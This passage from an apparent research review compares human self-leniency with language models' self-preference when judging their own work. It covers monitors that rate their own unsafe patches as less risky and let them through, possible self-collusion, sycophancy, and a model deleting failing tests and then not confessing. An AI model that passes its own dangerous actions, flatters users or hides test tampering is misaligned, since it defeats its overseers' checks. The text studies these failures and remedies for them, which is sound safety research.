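Any of the four causes can easily explain leniency, so hypercrisy, or judging oneself more harshly than others, is a useful test of them. People judged themselves more harshly than they judged close friends. They also judged themselves more harshly than they judged a stranger after an AI adviser had objected to their choice. Consistency could explain the second case if people feel bound by advice they asked for. Guilt, or a wish to be seen admitting fault, would fit the self-image explanation. Familiarity doesn't explain either case.

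In models, the clearest case concerns originality. After Chae and colleagues made the corrections that removed the overall self-preference, judges who weren't told who had chosen each set of story ingredients rated their own sets slightly lower for originality than other models' sets, by 0.13 points. There was no such penalty for the other three qualities. Familiarity can explain the lower ratings, because a set that a model would choose itself is unsurprising to that model, and unsurprising things don't seem original. Modesty can't explain them, since the judges weren't told which sets were their own.

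The penalty disappeared when the sets carried labels. Judges rated a set labelled as their own higher on originality, as on every other quality. So the same judge may rate its work lower because it seems familiar but higher because it is labelled as its own, and a single cause can't produce both effects.

Reputation can also make a model look self-critical. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised the scores of blog posts and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed biased toward itself and Gemini against itself. In the study of assigned identities, GPT-4o associated pleasant words more with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, than with OpenAI's, Sam Altman, even when it had been told that it was ChatGPT. What a model has learned about a name can evidently affect its judgments more than the fact that the name is its own.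 People from low-status groups also sometimes show weaker favouritism toward their own group.

### Does a model need a motive?

One could object that people make excuses because they want to feel that they are good, whereas a model doesn't want to feel anything. If so, the two biases are alike only in their outcome.

The best reason to take the question seriously is that a motive makes behaviour flexible. If Ruth wants to think well of herself and someone refutes one excuse for her expense claim, she will find another. If something else restores her self-respect, she may not need an excuse. Self-affirmation theory, a version of dissonance theory, holds that people are protecting their sense of being good and capable. It implies that praise for something unrelated should make them less defensive about a fault.

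The same experiment could test whether a model has something that works like a need for a good self-image. If it does, unrelated praise should lower its ratings of its own bad patches toward the ratings it gives in a fresh conversation. If the model merely carries the tone of earlier text forward, praise should raise the ratings or leave them unchanged.

Some psychologists think people don't need a motive either. In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as an alternative to dissonance, arguing that people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. A woman who notices that she always takes the stairs may conclude that she likes exercise, without having any discomfort to relieve. A model in a conversation is even closer to an observer's position, since it may have only the text to go by. If it reads that it forwarded the documents and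 infers that this must have been acceptable, it is reasoning the way Bem thought people do.

Self-perception would also explain the effect of choice on GPT-4o. A freely chosen essay reveals more about the writer's opinion than one written on demand, so a reader predicting the writer's next opinion would give it more weight. Language models learn to predict what comes next. This inference requires no self-image or discomfort, but the model must treat the writer of the essay and the author of the next answer as the same character.

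But self-perception may not cover the cases that matter most. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept that self-perception applies when people's views are vague, and dissonance when their actions clearly contradict their beliefs. The leaked documents look like a clear contradiction, given Claude Opus 4's two ratings. However, the ratings came from separate conversations, and in the one with the low rating, the model had taken no position that its action could contradict. Researchers could ask for the risk rating first, then have the model take the action and rate it again in the same conversation. A person with a firm view would feel some conflict after acting against it. If the model keeps its high rating, its leniency probably depended on having no stated view, as self-perception would suggest.

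Lehr and colleagues add that consistency effects also appear in animals that seem to lack language, so learning from text can't be the only way to acquire them. They think GPT-4o is most likely showing an emergent mimicry of people, but that this mimicry still matters because it affects what the model does. Cummins and colleagues reply that a sense of self adds nothing to the explanation unless the evidence favours it over ordinary sensitivity to wording. That is a fair demand, and researchers can meet it without settling whether a model feels anything. They can test whether changes such as praise, a free choice or a stated opinion shift the judgments of people and models in the same direction.

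By that standard, the most promising shared cause is consistency with what one has already done, provided that it works by inference from past behavior rather than by discomfort at contradicting it. The evidence is stronger in models, where researchers can hold the text fixed. In people, the best-known experimental support for it recently failed a large test, so a common cause is still a hypothesis for both.

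## What makes self-judgment less lenient

Researchers don't yet know whether leniency toward oneself has the same cause in people and in models, but they have tried similar remedies on both. The oldest is to judge an act as though one didn't know who did it.

### Judging as a stranger would

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed that people examine their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone who knows the facts but has no stake in them. He thought people are partial to themselves both while they act and when they look back, because thinking badly of oneself is unpleasant. John Rawls used a related idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he asked what rules people would choose for their society behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own talents or social position and so can't favour themselves.

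Both thought experiments require people to set aside something they know, which is difficult. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact can't accurately estimate what they would have thought without it. Instructions and incentives don't solve the problem. Ruth can ask herself what she would think of the $60 dinner if Tom had claimed it, but she will answer knowing that the claim is hers.

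One way to make people less lenient toward their own conduct is to hide that it is theirs, as Bell and colleagues did when they attributed participants' own racist behaviours to a fellow student. This works only if people don't recognise the act, so it is more useful in experiments than in checking expense claims.

### A copy that doesn't know

A new conversation with a language model contains nothing from the old one, so the model has no access to information it had a moment ago. Christian and Mazor used this to reduce bias in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They studied race and gender bias and sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with its user), so their results don't directly concern a model's leniency toward its own conduct.

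Their sycophancy test still resembles a measurement of L, with the user in place of the self. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, and always showed the model both sides' accounts, changing only their order and which one was labeled "my side". They measured the model's preference in log-odds, where 0 means even odds and 5 means more than 99% certainty. Moving the label from one side to the other shifted the preference by 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1.

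Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly. Qwen stayed strongly biased, and GPT-4.1 overcorrected and sided against the user. Asking a model to pretend it didn't know something could also backfire. In decisions such as loans and promotions, including race and gender in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.9 log-odds. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know these details, the shift grew to 9.2.

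Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading the reply. The model was meant to rewrite the case without the biasing details, ask its copy for a decision, and take that decision into account. On their own, the models used the tool in at most 35% of the race and gender cases. They also left clues in their prompts, such as "he" or "she". In the disputes, they rarely used the tool and often gave the copy too little information.

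For the main test, the researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. In the race and gender cases, this removed any significant bias toward or against a group. In the disputes, it greatly reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. (Qwen also accepted favourable verdicts more often, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. Its overall rate, 85%, is lower than both of the rates it should average.)

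Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The evidence does not establish this, because a judge who sincerely but wrongly believed that the user was right would also overrule an unfavourable verdict more often.

An agent could check its own work with the same procedure by sending its patch to a copy of itself without saying who wrote it. The copy might still recognise the style, so this would hide authorship less completely than deleting a person's gender from a loan application hides gender. If the agent can overrule the copy, it might do so mainly when the verdict is unfavourable, which would bring the leniency back. Developers could avoid this by acting on the copy's verdict directly.

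### Starting a new conversation

A simpler remedy is to always move the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Khullar and colleagues think this makes the failures they found relatively easy to avoid.

Asking a model to judge a transcript in a new conversation costs more money than asking a follow-up question in the original one. When a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results that it can reuse for the next message. In a new conversation, it has to process the transcript again, which could be expensive if an agent has been working for hours.

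Developers may also not notice that they need the remedy. They often test a monitor (a model that checks actions for danger) on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. Suppose a monitor blocks any patch that it rates at 7 or more for risk. It rates other models' unsafe patches at 9 in the test and blocks them all, but in use it rates its own equally unsafe patches at 5 and lets them through. The test would not reveal this, so Khullar and colleagues advise developers who keep using follow-up questions not to rely mainly on fixed examples.

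If a model keeps approving its own dangerous actions, safety researchers could mistake this bias for deliberate collusion with itself. Khullar and colleagues warn that the pattern isn't decisive evidence of collusion, because models that are very unlikely to be scheming also show it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new conversation also helps a model find mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

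| Review | F1 | Difference from fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% | |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | p = 0.26 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | p = 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | p = 0.004 |

So a fresh session was clearly better only than a second review in the same session, and those two reviews also differed in language, which may explain part of the difference. Song's first version claimed more, but he later found that 92% of the problems reported in one of the three same-session runs appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He excluded that run because he couldn't confirm that the model had produced them. If he had kept it, all three differences would have been statistically significant.

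Song's study may also miss the most important kind of leniency, which is leniency toward a model's own mistakes, because the errors it tested were planted. It therefore shares some of the weakness of the fixed examples that Khullar and colleagues warn about. For an agent rating the danger of its own actions, Khullar and colleagues provide much stronger evidence than Song for starting a new conversation.

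### Someone else's verdict

Companies don't let employees approve their own expense claims, and journals don't let scientists review their own papers, but outside judges can be partial too. People judged their close friends more gently than themselves, so Ruth's best friend might audit her less strictly than she would audit herself. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a friend is another model from the same family, meaning a series from one developer, such as GPT or Claude.

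Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers modelled each judge's score roughly as

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ + λ

Here a and b allow for a judge that is stricter than people or spreads its scores differently. The term γ applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and λ only when another model from its family did. In one of the paper's simulated examples, b is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. The judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an answer from outside its family 0.40, although people rated both at 0.5.

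The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These effects were small, with a self-bias of around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could change which of them ranks higher.

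Noise in the human ratings may inflate the estimates. If the ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, a judge whose model family writes better answers will look biased. The three raters agreed completely 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families, so noise in the human ratings is less likely to explain the whole effect.

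In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference separately from self-preference, because no judge saw its own answers. Judges from four families of openly available models compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The table shows the share of the vote each family's answers received, with ties counting as half.

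| Family of the answers | Vote from same-family judge | Average vote from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Qwen and Yi judges favored answers from their own model families by the same amount when different judges' verdicts on the same answers were compared. This comparison keeps answer quality from distorting the result. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's slightly below zero, only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

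Familiarity may explain much of this preference. The judge's perplexity was about 2 on answers from its own family and about 4 on answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was, the link between family and votes shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused that part of the link, since something else might make an answer both predictable and appealing.

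A judge's habit of choosing whichever answer comes first can hide its preference for its own model family. The judges named a different winner in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and Gemma did so in 79%. The researchers counted these contradictory verdicts as ties, so any preference in them disappeared from the results. Among the consistent verdicts, the average family advantage was 21 points, compared with 6.7 across all verdicts, though this selected group may not be typical.

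Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families when no human ratings are available. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel. But even a balanced panel can favour some candidates. If it includes judges from the GPT and Claude families, the advantages of GPT and Claude candidates roughly cancel out, but a candidate from a family with no judge on the panel is still worse off. A stricter rule would allow only judges unrelated to either candidate.

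### Mirrors, warnings and interviews

If leniency comes partly from avoiding an honest look at oneself, making that look harder to avoid might reduce it. Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1999 by adding a mirror to their coin task. Most people who flip the coin in that task end up with the good job, but those who faced the mirror while deciding got it only about half the time, as expected from a fair coin.

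The mirror reduced cheating, but the experiment was small and needs a large replication. Cheating was also all it measured, and a mirror might make people behave better without making them judge themselves more fairly.

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports five preregistered studies of a related bias, people's tendency to judge wrongdoing less harshly when they benefit from it. None of the participants judged their own acts. In the first study, almost 700 people typed tongue twisters, and the researchers told them all that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another player. A fictitious "decider" then either fairly gave them the larger penalty or unfairly gave it to the other player.

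Participants rated the unfair decider who had spared them as more moral than the fair one who hadn't (4.35 against 3.88 on a 7-point scale). Participants who had first read a warning about self-interest rated the unfair decider lower (4.06 against 4.32), though that difference could be due to chance, so the warning seems to have eliminated the bias.

The warning failed in the fifth study, in which 641 participants read about acts such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes. They judged the culprit less harshly when they stood to gain, with or without the warning. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the studies may matter more than the warning itself. The first study compared an unfair act with a fair one, so participants could use the advice to judge by fairness to decide which decider to rate higher. Every culprit in the fifth study had done something wrong, so the same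 advice was less useful.

Holding people accountable, by telling them they would have to justify their judgments in writing or in a recorded interview, didn't reduce the bias in any of the studies that tried it. Some participants were told to justify their judgments by reference to norms of justice. The threat may have been too weak. In the third study, people who expected an interview rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 5.5 out of 7, but the control group's rating was already 4.6. The participants were also anonymous and online, with no boss or colleague to face afterwards.

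Lu and colleagues also suggest that requiring people to give reasons may lead them to prepare a defence of the judgment they have already made. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that people work to excuse themselves. But preventing that work doesn't reliably make people less lenient either. In six studies with 1,680 participants, Miazek and Bocian (2025, *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*) found that the bias persisted however much mental capacity people had available.

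Warnings don't seem to work better on models than on people. An instruction to be unbiased barely changed how often models favoured products linked to their assigned identity. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Mirror* that reminding a model judge about self-preference corrected none of its biased votes.

### Rewarding honest confessions

Training can instead remove the reward for leniency. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own violations. After the model answers a request as usual, it is asked for a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions in letter and in spirit.

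The model receives one reward for its answer, which doesn't depend on the confession, and another for the confession, which depends only on whether the confession is honest. Suppose a model has to fix a program and instead deletes the tests that the program fails. If the grader of the answer doesn't notice, the model still receives the answer reward. Admitting the deletion then earns the confession reward without reducing the answer reward, while claiming to have fixed the program risks losing the confession reward. Air-safety programmes use a similar incentive when they don't penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

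The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. That assumption could fail if a model learned to write false confessions that the grader believed. The model often confessed honestly when its answer had misled the user, but training improved this only modestly, so it is also uncertain how much the training itself helped.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it misbehaved in 10% of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to 44% of its violations. OpenAI attributes many of the missed confessions to the model not realising that it had done anything wrong, which rewarding honesty can't easily fix. The method makes violations more likely to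 be discovered but doesn't prevent them.

Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a technique that implicitly presents the judged text as the model's own. They found models to be lenient in this kind of setting, so if confession training works there without hiding who the author is, that would be evidence against a structural bias. But a high rate of honest confessions doesn't show that L is near zero, because the same model might report even more violations in another model's answer. Researchers could test this by having the model report on identical answers, attributed once to itself and once to another model, before and after training.

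### Changing the judge from the inside

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove self-preference by altering a model's internal activity while it judged. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which summary was better, so the researchers could tell which of the judge's votes for itself were deserved.

In one method, the researchers recorded the judge's internal activity during biased and unbiased votes and calculated the average difference. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the judge's activity during new comparisons. In another method, they searched for a vector that made the unbiased vote more likely. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of biased votes, deserved votes for itself and correct votes for GPT-3.5.

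The table shows the share of votes that each method changed. The two steering results come from vectors that the researchers built without telling the judge which summary was its own.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged steering vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised steering vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

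A perfect remedy would change every vote in the first column and none in the others. The averaged vector seems mainly to have made the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. If the judge had cast 100 votes of each kind, this vector would have corrected 97 votes and spoiled 110. The optimised vector would have corrected 97 and spoiled 97. Only fine-tuning would have made the judge more accurate, correcting 49 votes and spoiling 19.

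The actual balance depends on how many votes of each kind a judge casts, and the experiment covers one small model on one kind of task. Still, the result gives a reason not to evaluate a remedy only by how much self-preference it removes, because a judge that always votes for its rival has no self-preference but gives useless verdicts.
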